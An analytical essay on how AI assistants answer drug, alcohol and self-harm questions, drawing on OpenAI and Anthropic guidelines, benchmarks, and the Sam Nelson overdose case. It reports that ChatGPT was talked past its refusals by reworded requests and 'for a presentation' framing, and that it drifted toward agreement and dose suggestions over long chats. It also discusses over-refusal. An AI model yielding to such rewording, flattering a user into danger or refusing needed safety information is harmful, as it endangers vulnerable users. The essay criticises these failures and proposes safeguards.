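OpenAI sets a root-level rule that the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. The rule applies even when the user hasn't mentioned self-harm, if the context strongly suggests a danger. In one sample conversation, a user says he has lost his job, can't pay the rent, and wants to know where to buy a rope. The assistant should respond to the possible suicide risk and not name a store. Telling most people where to buy a rope is harmless, but this user's circumstances rightly change the answer.

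The sample conversation on eating disorders is less convincing. A user who hates her body asks how to starve herself without other people noticing. The recommended reply validates her feelings, tells her that starvation and secrecy aren't healthy, and offers alternative ways "to get to what you want," which may be to become dangerously thin. The reply is a gentle refusal, but it doesn't reduce harm, since it contains none of the medical warnings that could protect her if she goes ahead.

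OpenAI also discusses someone who hasn't slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths, and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The trip is legal and the money is presumably his, but OpenAI says the assistant should suggest rest and a conversation with someone he trusts instead of searching for flights. In a different week, the man might want the assistant to delay him this way. An assistant that treated a gambler the same way would decline to place his bet at the height of a craving, but a craving differs from mania, and most people who want to bet on a game are well. The example gives little guidance on where, between mania and an ordinary wish to bet, an assistant should stop acting on request.

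### The 2026 revision and the user's better judgment

OpenAI published a new Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment where their instructions run out, so the company reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes minimizing harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Respecting firm boundaries favors refusing the woman with the cocaine, but accounting for consequences could favor answering her, since it is foreseeable that she will take it anyway.

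In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions line by line and judges the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old, with the same red lines and essentially the same ranking of authority. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Someone asking for help with a craving he has disowned is one such case.

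One new passage applies directly to the drinker. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the assistant should consider how a user might respond if he saw consequences he had overlooked or had longer to think. For example, he might regret sending an angry email. The assistant can raise this and help him reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. For the drinker, this leads to something close to risk-reducing help. The assistant can remind him that he wanted to stop and, if he still means to drink, answer his question.

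Unlike the man with the email, the drinker told the assistant a few days ago what he thinks on reflection, so it doesn't have to predict this. The gambler went further and told it to "say no." That is an instruction, so the rules about conflicting instructions apply to it.

Under the October 2025 rules, a later message from the same person supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts. If the gambler writes "Forget what I said last week," his advance request lapses immediately, and he can bet on tonight's game. He could cancel the day's notice suggested earlier just as easily. He has somewhat more protection if he simply asks which team to back, because OpenAI wants the assistant to follow the intent behind an instruction and, when in doubt, to assume that earlier context is still relevant. An assistant that reads "say no" this way will decline the first time he asks, but it can't keep refusing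 for long.

OpenAI has good reason to have its assistant follow a user's latest instruction over earlier ones in ordinary work, such as editing a spreadsheet, where people often change their minds and don't want to argue with software. An optional setting would suit the gambler better than changing the rule for everyone. He could turn it on when calm, and turning it off would take a day.

### Anthropic's constitution

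Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), gives fewer rules and more reasons. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions and to care about their long-term wellbeing. When the two conflict over something legal that endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean toward autonomy. The drinker's request fits that description as long as he doesn't drive and nobody depends on him tonight. The woman's doesn't, because cocaine is illegal, so Claude has to weigh her autonomy along with the other considerations in her case.

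Under the constitution, it is fine for someone to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. The situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

The test gives a clear answer about the gambler and about reassurance. Many of the OCD forum posters in Barkhuff's study wanted to stop asking for reassurance, so they plainly didn't endorse it. The test is less help with someone like Henden's interviewee John, who bought vodka with relief on leaving rehab and came to see things differently only months later. If he had reflected that first evening, he might well have endorsed buying it. If the test means reflection with hindsight, Claude would have to guess what people will think later, and that guess could become an excuse for overruling them.

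Askell and colleagues regard moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful, and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive. Lecturing the drinker about his broken resolution would be the first kind of mistake, and cheerfully helping him every Friday for a year would be the second. The reply on any one Friday could be the same whether or not the help is enabling. Repetition makes the help enabling, and an assistant can notice the repetition only if it remembers earlier conversations.

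Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses. Even then, Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk. This resembles the earlier proposal to make an exception to advance requests when someone is in immediate danger.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and he thinks the difference has widened. Each approach has a drawback for someone about to take a drug. OpenAI's rule about stated intent is predictable but applies to people it shouldn't. Claude can make an exception for the woman with the cocaine, but she can't know beforehand whether it will, and an outside tester can't easily tell whether a given refusal violated the constitution.

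### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025. The assistant should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, without talking down to them or treating them as adults. OpenAI asks for extra care with dangerous substances, self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a further update in August 2026 that clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers personally.

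AI assistants have good reason to be more cautious with teenagers. Fewer teenagers than adults have a settled drinking habit, so an answer about how to drink could do more to raise the chance that they drink. An assistant also can't tell a 17-year-old who drinks every weekend from a 13-year-old who is curious.

Assistants should still answer minors' questions while taking extra care with them. A 15-year-old whose friend has passed out at a party may hesitate to call an ambulance because they will both be in trouble. The assistant should tell her to call anyway and stay with him. The rule about secrets also applies here. It makes sense to encourage her to tell an adult, but if she thinks the assistant will report her, she may never ask for help.

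Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT before these rules existed. For *Fake Friend* (2025), they posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then collected 1,200 replies to 60 prompts and judged 53% of them harmful. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get the answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend.

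That workaround is predictable in a system that responds to stated intent, and it means the system is least effective at stopping the most determined users. It refuses a nervous teenager who admits that the question is about herself but gives the plan to one who has learned to mention a school project.

Later products have not satisfied the critics. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that another group, Common Sense Media, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and found failures in five key areas.

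### From flat refusals to partial answers

OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle risky questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the new method. Older training mostly taught a model to comply fully or refuse, depending on whether it judged the request harmful. That works badly for questions that can serve a good or a bad purpose, because the whole answer depends on the model's guess about the purpose. The newer training evaluates the answer itself and teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy.

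In simplified form, the training scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. Suppose the woman with the cocaine could get one of three replies, scored here with invented numbers. A detailed guide to a bigger high might score 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, or 0.09 overall. A bare refusal might score 1.0 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, or 0.1 overall. A reply that covers interactions, warning signs and when to call an ambulance might score 0.95 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, or 0.67 overall. Training pushes the model toward the third reply. Offering a safer alternative can also count as helpful, so a model that declines the main request still gains by adding one.

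In Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, models trained this way were more helpful, and safer on questions with mixed purposes. Their mistakes also tended to be less severe. This is plausible, because a model that misjudges someone's purpose has given only a partial answer.

The result depends on what the policy counts as safe, which the method doesn't decide. If the policy treats any practical advice to someone who plans to use a drug as facilitating a crime, the third reply might score 0.1 for safety and 0.07 overall, which is lower than the refusal. The score also covers only the text of the reply, so a refusal counts as fully safe even if the woman then takes something she would have avoided with a warning. The earlier table for the drinker included the expected harm of refusing him, but this safety score leaves that kind of harm out.

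Partial answers therefore make risk-reducing help possible within OpenAI's system but don't guarantee it. They are also harder to get right than flat refusals, because they can include errors about pharmacology.

### How accurate the safety information is

The most direct test of that pharmacology is HRIPBench, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its basic data set has 2,160 items, each with a question, a correct answer and the evidence for it. Each question requires the model to check whether something lies within a safety boundary, provide a number or infer the risk of using several substances together.

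Wang and colleagues ran the models with and without retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that let the models draw on passages from a specialized collection. Without it, they had only their instructions and training. The leading models of the time still struggled to give accurate information, and some of their errors could have put people in serious danger. Wang and colleagues concluded that the use of such models for harm reduction should be cautiously constrained.

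A model that calls a dangerous drug combination safe could get someone killed. Calling a fairly safe combination deadly does less damage at first, but people who use drugs often know from experience when a warning is exaggerated, and they may then ignore the next one. A single accuracy score can't show which of these mistakes a model tends to make.

The numerical task matters less for an assistant that follows the advice given earlier and doesn't work out amounts for people. OpenAI's rules also tell the assistant to leave detailed instructions and calculations out of answers about hazardous subjects. The task on combinations matters a great deal, because a warning about mixing substances is probably the most valuable thing an assistant can offer. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and today's almost certainly know more. But answering the benchmark's questions correctly isn't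 quite enough, because they name the substances involved, while a real user may forget to mention a sleeping pill or may not know what is in a powder.

Clinicians can also miss errors when an answer reads well. In *Evaluating generative AI responses to real-world drug-related questions*, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) asked addiction clinicians to rate answers from ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 to questions from online recovery forums. The clinicians rated the answers highly overall, but some answers overlooked suicidal thoughts, gave the wrong emergency helplines, or endorsed detoxing at home. The advice also changed with the phrasing of the question.

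The home detox answers were risky even though they didn't encourage drug use. A heavy daily drinker who stops abruptly can have seizures, so a reply that congratulates him on quitting tonight could be more dangerous than advice on drinking with precautions. A company that checked only whether its assistant facilitates drinking would miss this. Llama 2 and the ChatGPT of that period are long outdated, but any system that assumes abstinence is the safe answer could easily make the same mistake.

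### A week with seven chatbots

Most tests consist of single questions, but someone with a drinking problem may return to a chatbot every evening. Uscher-Pines and colleagues (2026) tried to capture this repeated use in *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, published in NEJM AI. They invented a man who was worried about his drinking and, posing as him, talked with seven chatbots over seven days. Clinicians then rated the chatbots' responses.

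The chatbots differed widely in overall quality. They did best on empathy and worst on the quality of their information. A drinker is more likely to act on advice from something that seems to understand him, so warmth increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. A user comparing two chatbots would also notice at once if one was warmer, but might never discover that it was less accurate.

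The simulation was limited to one fictional drinker, who couldn't get drunk, lose his temper or stop replying. The ratings also measured the chatbots' text, whereas the trials in the Cochrane review of digital alcohol programs measured how much people drank. The simulation therefore can't show whether a highly rated chatbot would reduce anyone's drinking or whether a low-rated one would do harm.

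OpenAI has published measurements for related problems. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports results on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader found that 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies matched the behavior OpenAI wanted, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company also reported on psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, but gave no such figure for drugs or alcohol. These scores measure only whether the assistant follows the rules, and, as with the rule on stated intent, following them can sometimes leave a user worse off.

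### What practitioners want

Harm reduction workers have begun to consider what they would want from AI assistants. For *Positioning AI Tools to Support Online Harm Reduction Practice*, Wang, Jacques and Diao (2025) held a workshop with academics, practitioners and a moderator of an online community for people who use drugs. The participants saw advantages in chatbots, which can answer immediately, in many languages, and perhaps with less stigma than people meet at a clinic. They also thought a chatbot's usefulness would depend on whether it followed harm reduction principles, understood the user's situation, communicated well, and had clear limits on what it would do.

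A workshop can't show whether a chatbot would meet those conditions, and the participants were mostly people who study or provide services. But the list shows that factual knowledge is only a small part of the problem. A model could answer all 2,160 items of HRIPBench correctly and still begin its reply to the drinker with a paragraph about his resolution, or list nine other warnings before the one about sleeping pills.

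An alternative to improving general assistants is to build a specialized one, as a British charity did with Drugbot, a chatbot for questions about drugs. Unlike ChatGPT's developers, the builders of such a chatbot can assume that people come to ask about drugs, and they don't need a rule that also covers bombs. Like a needle exchange, a charity can also openly decide to help people without requiring abstinence, and it has less to fear from bad press about what its chatbot discusses.

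The disadvantage of a specialized assistant is that people have to know it exists and choose to open it. A drinker might instead write to the general assistant he already uses for work emails. That assistant could refer him to the specialized one, which would be better than only refusing, but some people won't follow the link. If someone is already holding sleeping pills, the general assistant should give a short warning itself and then mention the specialized one.

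### How often assistants refuse, and what people do next

Nobody seems to know how often assistants refuse questions about drugs. One 2026 essay reports that a search found no published study of this or of where users go after an assistant refuses them.

Such a study would not be hard to run. McBain and colleagues (2025) did something similar for suicide in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude matched the clinicians' ratings at both extremes, always answering the very-low-risk questions directly and never the very-high-risk ones. Gemini also never directly answered the very-high-risk questions, but it often declined even factual questions about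 statistics.

A version of the test for drugs should include each question twice, once in the abstract and once with a stated plan to use the drug. The difference in refusal rates would show how much less likely users are to get an answer when they disclose their plans. Researchers should also record what information comes with a refusal, because a refusal that lists the signs of an overdose still gives the user most of what an answer would.

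What people do after a refusal is harder to find out. Some rephrase the question, as the researchers posing as teenagers did. Others probably try a search engine, a friend or a forum, where the advice ranges from careful to reckless, and a few may call the helpline they were given. The rest either drop the plan or go ahead knowing no more than before.

The proportions matter a lot, as another set of invented figures shows. Suppose an assistant refuses to advise 100 people who plan to use a drug. Twenty drop the plan, 30 find equally good advice elsewhere and go ahead, and 50 go ahead without advice. If the assistant had answered, 95 would have gone ahead with its advice. Uninformed use does 100 units of harm per person. If good advice lowers that to 60, refusing leads to 50 × 100 + 30 × 60 = 6,800 units of harm, and answering leads to 95 × 60 = 5,700. If advice lowers it only to 90, refusing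 leads to 7,700 units and answering to 8,550. With these proportions, answering is better only if the advice makes drug use at least 23% less harmful.

If only five people dropped the plan after a refusal, the same number as after an answer, even slightly useful advice would justify answering. Defenders of refusals therefore need to show that refusals change people's minds, and defenders of answers need to show that the advice works, but neither side has the evidence to do so.

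AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence. They can count how often users who are refused ask again in different words, and check whether those users have stopped mentioning their plans by the third attempt. They could also ask users who agree to be contacted what happened later that night. Chat logs don't show what someone did after closing the chat, so a survey of people who use drugs, recruited through needle exchanges or festivals, would probably reveal more.

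## The death of Sam Nelson and a standard for drug advice by AI

There is at least one detailed public record of what a user did after an AI assistant refused a request. On November 19, 2023, Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old Californian, asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high. Kratom is a supplement people take as a painkiller or to get high. He said he couldn't find much information online and didn't want to overdose by accident. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't give guidance on using substances and referred him to a health care professional. He wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

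Eighteen months later Sam Nelson died of an overdose, hours after asking ChatGPT about drugs he was taking. His parents are suing OpenAI, and lawyers and ethicists have begun to ask what standard an assistant's drug advice should meet.

### From refusal to advice

Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his chat logs to SFGATE, which described them in *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). He used ChatGPT for psychology homework, computer trouble and talk about his anxiety and depression, and he kept asking about drugs. When it refused a request, he often rephrased it. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine a high dose of Xanax, an anti-anxiety medication, with cannabis. ChatGPT said no. He changed "high dose" to "moderate amount," and it told him what kind of cannabis to choose and how much Xanax to take. Later it helped him plan a cough syrup trip.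 When he said he might take more next time, it praised his "good harm reduction instincts."

On May 17, 2025, someone, apparently a friend, typed on Nelson's account that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose of Xanax. ChatGPT called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours its replies softened. It advised him on lowering his tolerance so that Xanax would affect him more, and said Xanax could relieve nausea from kratom. He then seems to have taken the two together. He asked about blurred vision but said he didn't want to hear about the dangers because "I don't want to worry." ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs could be depressing his nervous system but told him the effect was probably temporary. Nelson survived the episode.

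That month he told his mother about his drinking, and on May 30 they went to a clinic and agreed on a plan for further treatment. Shortly after midnight he told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a small amount of Xanax would help with the nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he hadn't had other depressants such as alcohol. It also said that Xanax could calm his body, suggested a dose in case the symptoms felt intense, and offered more help if he was still nauseous in an hour. That afternoon his mother found him not breathing. Toxicology tests found alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which together had probably suppressed his breathing.

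### The lawsuit

In January 2026 Turner-Scott told SFGATE that she didn't have the energy to sue. She and Nelson's stepfather, Angus Scott, filed suit in San Francisco on May 12.

The logs show that ChatGPT's replies changed, but the parents' explanation is so far only an allegation. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), they say ChatGPT was still refusing Nelson's drug questions in April 2024 and began to answer them after OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, that May. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to about a week so that it could launch before a Google announcement. They also blame the model's design, saying it flattered users, backed down when Nelson objected, and drew out conversations. ChatGPT had stored that he had a "severe" substance use disorder and, they say, used this to personalize its drug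 advice. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorized practice of medicine.

The two sides' public statements don't settle how to interpret the last exchange. One of the parents' lawyers, quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, says ChatGPT gave no warning that the mixture could be fatal. That is hard to reconcile with the logs unless calling a mixture "dangerous" is very different from warning that it could be fatal. PPC Land reports that, according to the parents' own complaint, ChatGPT had written earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives in a certain way is "how people stop breathing." OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company adds that the version Nelson used is no longer available, that ChatGPT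 doesn't replace medical care, and that it has since strengthened the safeguards.

No court appears to have ruled on the parents' claims yet. In February 2026 the same San Francisco court had consolidated twelve other suits over ChatGPT, most of them about delusions, suicide and psychological harm, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Turner-Scott took her case to Congress in September and asked who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice, according to CINA Radio's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026).

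### Harm reduction done badly, or compliance with a warning

Parts of the last exchange look like harm reduction. Nelson wanted to avoid an overdose, and ChatGPT called the combination dangerous without lecturing him. It also named the most important condition for taking the Xanax, which was that he hadn't been drinking. He had been, so he wouldn't have taken the Xanax if he had followed that condition.

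But Nelson had said he felt sick and asked whether Xanax would help. He hadn't said he was going to take it, so there was no plan to make safer. ChatGPT gave him a reason to take it and an amount. It did little to make the kratom he had already taken less dangerous, except perhaps by suggesting that he lie propped up.

One way to tell harm reduction from compliance with a warning attached is to remove the warnings and look at the remaining advice. Here, the remaining advice is to add a second sedating drug, whereas the advice suggested for the drinker still includes a meal, a taxi and a sober friend. The exchange is therefore better described as compliance with a warning attached, even though ChatGPT used the vocabulary of harm reduction.

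ChatGPT also delivered the advice poorly. It was after midnight and Nelson had been drinking, but ChatGPT left him to apply the condition about alcohol himself. He might have taken in the amount and missed the condition. ChatGPT could have asked whether he'd had anything to drink. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist who reviewed the exchange for SFGATE, said he would never recommend that someone using kratom take any amount of another depressant, and he criticized AI for not asking the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

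None of this establishes that the reply caused his death. Nelson had apparently combined the two drugs before, and he might have taken the Xanax whatever ChatGPT wrote. He may also have taken a stronger relative of kratom that night. But ChatGPT had told him two weeks earlier that Xanax could help with this kind of nausea, so he may have gotten the idea from that.

The first refusal was a mistake too, though a much less dangerous one. Nelson had given a safety reason for asking. ChatGPT could have declined to tell him how to get very high and still warned him never to combine kratom with alcohol or sedatives.

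Nelson's parents want the court to order fixed refusals for questions about illicit drugs, an automatic end to conversations during medical crises, and fuller safety warnings. Fixed refusals have an advantage, since users can't get around them by swapping two words. But the parents' version might bring back the reply of November 2023, and it might not cover Nelson's last question, which was about a supplement and a prescription medicine. Ending the conversation in a crisis seems worse, because the most useful thing ChatGPT did on May 17 was tell Nelson to get help when he was in danger, and it needed to keep telling him.

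### Duties that courts have placed on pharmacists

A 2026 law review essay proposes a narrower refusal, modeled on court decisions about pharmacists. American courts once tended to hold pharmacists responsible only for dispensing the right pills and left the rest to the doctor, but a growing number now expect more of pharmacists. The essay relies mainly on four cases.

In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (Pennsylvania, 1986), a pharmacy filled a headache drug prescription that didn't state a maximum dose. The patient used far too much and was poisoned. The court held that the pharmacist should have called the doctor or made sure the patient understood the directions, and the jury put 65% of the fault on the pharmacy.

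In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (Illinois, 2002), a customer told the pharmacy that she was allergic to a class of painkillers. The pharmacy's computer flagged her new prescription, but the pharmacist overrode the alert without telling her, and she had a reaction. The court weighed how foreseeable and likely the injury was against the burden of preventing it and the consequences of imposing that burden. It recognized a narrow duty to warn, because the pharmacy already had the information and only needed to tell her or call her doctor. The essay applies this reasoning to Nelson. He had told ChatGPT about the kratom and asked about Xanax, so ChatGPT could have warned him properly without learning anything more.

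In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (Indiana, 1994), the court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous drug when a customer is using it unreasonably faster than the doctor prescribed. A pharmacist might miss one early refill but should notice the pattern by the fifth.

In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (Massachusetts, 2002), the pharmacy gave a customer a short list of side effects that left out a serious one. The court held that a pharmacy that takes on the job of informing customers must do so accurately and completely. According to the essay, the holding fits Nelson's last exchange especially well. By calling the combination dangerous and then suggesting an amount, ChatGPT may have given him the impression that someone had taken the danger into account.

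Requiring complete answers can also backfire. A company afraid of omitting anything could list forty side effects and make the one about breathing easy to miss, or decide that it is safest not to answer. An assistant's answer should count as complete if it includes the danger most likely to kill the user that night.

### Five principles for drug advice

From these cases and from public health practice, the essay derives five principles for assistants.

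The first is targeted refusal. An assistant should decline to tell people how to escalate a dose or combine drugs that shouldn't be taken together, but keep talking to them. The principle also needs to cover reducing a dose. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (October 2026) described Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who reduced her medication with ChatGPT's help and died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents say the chatbot misled her and have sued. A filter that checks only for illegal drugs or rising doses would have let her conversations through.

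The second principle is accurate information. Assistants should draw on pharmacological sources and explain drug interactions, signs of overdose and safer use. Models had trouble doing this in the 2025 accuracy tests, which for now limits how much detail an assistant should offer.

Third, warnings should not scold, and they should tell the user how to get care. For Nelson, the essay suggests refusing to give an amount, explaining that nausea could be a sign that his nervous system was slowing down, and giving him the number of Poison Control, an American helpline for poisonings and overdoses. This reply is much better than the one he got, but it doesn't ask about alcohol, the third drug in his blood.

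The fourth principle is minimal data retention, which means a company should keep only the data it needs for immediate safety. A company that fears lawsuits has an incentive to log everything for its defense, but people who use illegal drugs often avoid doctors because doctors keep records. Companies can also share health data for commercial reasons. GoodRx, an American prescription discount company, paid $1.5 million in a 2023 case over sharing customers' prescription data with Facebook and Google after promising privacy.

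This principle conflicts with the lesson of *Hooks*. A pharmacist notices the fifth early refill because the first four are on record. The essay recommends that an assistant look for patterns within a conversation, without surveillance across conversations. But Nelson's drug use escalated over eighteen months of separate chats, and no single chat would have shown that. A reasonable compromise is a short safety note that the user can read and delete, such as "has had an overdose." The assistant should use the note to give more urgent warnings. If it used the note to refuse more questions, people would soon learn to hide their history. According to Nelson's parents, ChatGPT already had such a note about him and misused it.

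The last principle is openness about limits. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* reports that medical disclaimers in AI replies fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Bringing back standard disclaimers probably wouldn't help much, because people skip them. A disclaimer like "I can't tell how well you're breathing, so you need someone with you" also tells the person what to do about the limitation.

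### Legal footing that depends on the drug and the state

The Petrie-Flom analysis, by Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, uses doctors as its model instead of pharmacists and reaches nearly the same conclusion. An American doctor who prescribes heroin commits a crime, but federal law doesn't prohibit the doctor from advising a patient who uses it. The American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends such counseling, and courts have required doctors to warn patients about interactions with illegal drugs. Etkin and Joralemon want a similar rule under which AI assistants would refuse to help anyone get illicit drugs but would not withhold life-saving information.

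The rule is easier to apply to some drugs than to others. Federal agencies endorse naloxone and most states permit fentanyl test strips, so advice about either is easy to defend. Psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, is harder because Oregon and Colorado let licensed facilitators give it to clients while federal law still prohibits it. The Petrie-Flom Center piece points out that the same dosing advice might support lawful therapy in Portland and a serious crime in Boise, and that assistants generally don't adjust their answers to the user's location.

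This argument is stronger against dosing advice than against warnings. The warning not to take an unfamiliar drug alone is sound in both cities, and no state forbids telling someone to call an ambulance. An assistant that gives only warnings and emergency advice is mostly unaffected by these local differences.

Etkin and Joralemon also want developers to train models to distinguish questions about safety from requests for help with drug use. This is difficult because one message can contain both. In his first message, Nelson asked how to get very high and how not to overdose, in consecutive sentences. An assistant has to separate the two requests and answer only the second.

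Companies have some reason to fear liability, because assistants don't have the legal immunities that protect staff at needle exchanges and poison control centers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a 14-year-old's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. On that reasoning, a company's decision to let its assistant name drug amounts might count as a design defect. The pharmacist cases come from four states, none of them California, so a court hearing the Nelson case could draw on them but wouldn't have to follow them.

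### What an assistant lacks

Like an AI assistant, a pharmacist doesn't watch people take their drugs, but the pharmacist controls the supply. When the court in *Hooks* told pharmacists to stop refilling, it was telling them to keep a dangerous drug out of someone's hands. If an assistant refuses to advise a user, the user still has the drug. Refusal therefore protects an assistant's user much less than it protects a pharmacist's customer, and the case for warnings is stronger.

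An assistant can't see the user. A worker at a supervised consumption site would notice someone swaying, slurring or turning pale, while ChatGPT had only Nelson's typed messages. An assistant can partly make up for this by asking what else the user has taken, when, and whether anyone is with them. People may answer wrongly, so it should never use their answers to approve taking more.

An AI assistant can't test a drug, and nobody can tell from a chat whether a powder contains fentanyl or a product sold as kratom is something stronger. The assistant can recommend a drug checking service where one exists, but it shouldn't assure anyone that an unknown product is safe.

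An AI assistant can't give naloxone to someone who has overdosed, turn him on his side or breathe for him. The most it can do is bring in someone who can, and it has to do that early, while the user is still reading its messages. Nelson was living at his mother's house that summer, so ChatGPT could have asked who was home and told him to wake them.

Age verification is another weakness, though it probably made little difference here. Nelson was 18 when he first asked and 19 when he died, so rules for under-18s wouldn't have applied. He was too young to drink legally, but that is a poor reason to withhold a warning about alcohol.

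A model's drift toward agreement may be the most serious problem, because it can undo every other safeguard. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer. The chat of May 17 is a clear example. A friend who had told him "you could die" that morning wouldn't be helping him get more out of Xanax by evening. OpenAI has since retired that model, and newer ones may well hold up better, but a company can't find out by testing single questions. It could also have a second model check each drug-related reply without access to the hours of friendly conversation before it. If the second model were given the fact that the person had taken one sedating drug and a draft reply that suggested another, it would block the reply.

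Finally, a company may profit when people keep using its product. The parents claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to prolong conversations. PPC Land reports that Nelson's messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month before his death. That is consistent with the claim, but a lonely person might write that much even to a chatbot that wasn't designed to hold his attention. When he told ChatGPT during a cough syrup trip that he was stuck in a loop of asking it things, it encouraged him to keep texting. Needle exchanges don't profit from keeping clients talking, but pharmacies do profit from refills, and the court in *Hooks* still required them to refuse some. A comparable duty would require assistants to interrupt a loop like Nelson's and suggest a person he could talk to.

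Drugbot, the specialized British chatbot, shows one way to do this. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes how it steers users toward human support when it detects signs of overdose risk, a wound or a first injection. Its developers refined it with health workers and then with feedback from people who use drugs. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told Filter that she wants people to supervise such systems too. Staff couldn't vet every reply about drugs from a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, but they could review a sample and the conversations in which someone seems to be overdosing. Such reviews would reduce users' privacy, so the company should tell users about them.

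### The comparison with other sources

Defenders of drug advice by AI can accept this whole list and reply, as the law review essay does, that it compares an assistant with a nurse, whom most users would never have asked. People who get no answer from a chatbot will ask a friend, a forum or a video site, and an assistant that doesn't judge them and has information on thousands of drug interactions could easily be better. Brenda Curtis, who studies chatbots' answers about addiction at the US National Institutes of Health, told Filter that chatbots' low cost and anonymity matter in a field with so much stigma, though she wants strict safeguards.

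This argument is a good reason for an assistant to answer, but it doesn't show how good the answer has to be. On a forum, other people can object when someone posts a reckless suggestion. ChatGPT lacked that protection, so Nelson got confident answers from a single source that had his history and sided with him.

The company can also choose between a careful reply and a careless one, not just between its assistant and a forum, and the careful reply costs it almost nothing. Design-defect claims often depend on whether a safer design was feasible. A reply that asked Nelson about alcohol, told him not to take Xanax and referred him to Poison Control was clearly feasible in 2025, even if many forum posts were worse than the reply he got.

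### An answer for the man who plans to drink tonight

A reply to the drinker that follows these principles could begin with his wish to stop and the two facts the assistant most needs:

> You told me you want to stop drinking, and I can still help with that, tonight or tomorrow. First, have you taken any sleeping pills, anxiety medication or opioid painkillers today? And have you been drinking heavily every day?

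The second question has to come early because, if he drinks heavily every day, the assistant should suggest seeing a doctor before encouraging him to skip tonight's drinks.

He may not answer, so the most important warning shouldn't wait:

> Don't combine alcohol with any of those medicines, including at bedtime. Together they can stop your breathing.

Next come precautions that he can take while sober, so that they don't depend on his judgment later:

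> Before you drink anything, have a meal, give your car keys to someone else, and ask a friend who isn't drinking to stay with you.

The friend needs to know what to look for, since the man may be in no state to notice it himself:

> Could you show this to your friend? If you can't be woken, have a seizure, breathe slowly or unevenly, or turn pale or blue, they should call an ambulance, lay you on your side and stay with you. They shouldn't leave you to sleep it off.

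The reply can close with the warning about withdrawal:

> If you do drink heavily every day, please don't stop suddenly on your own. A doctor can help you do it safely.

This is short enough to read on a phone. It leaves out what to drink, how much to drink, and any suggestion that he has earned a drink or is bound to have one.

Some of his possible replies call for a refusal or an emergency response:

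| What he writes next | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| He asks which drink will get him drunk fastest | Decline, and leave the safety advice in place |
| He asks how much he can drink with a sleeping pill | Refuse to name an amount, tell him not to combine them, and ask whether he has already taken one |
| He says he will drive | Tell him not to, and offer to book a taxi |
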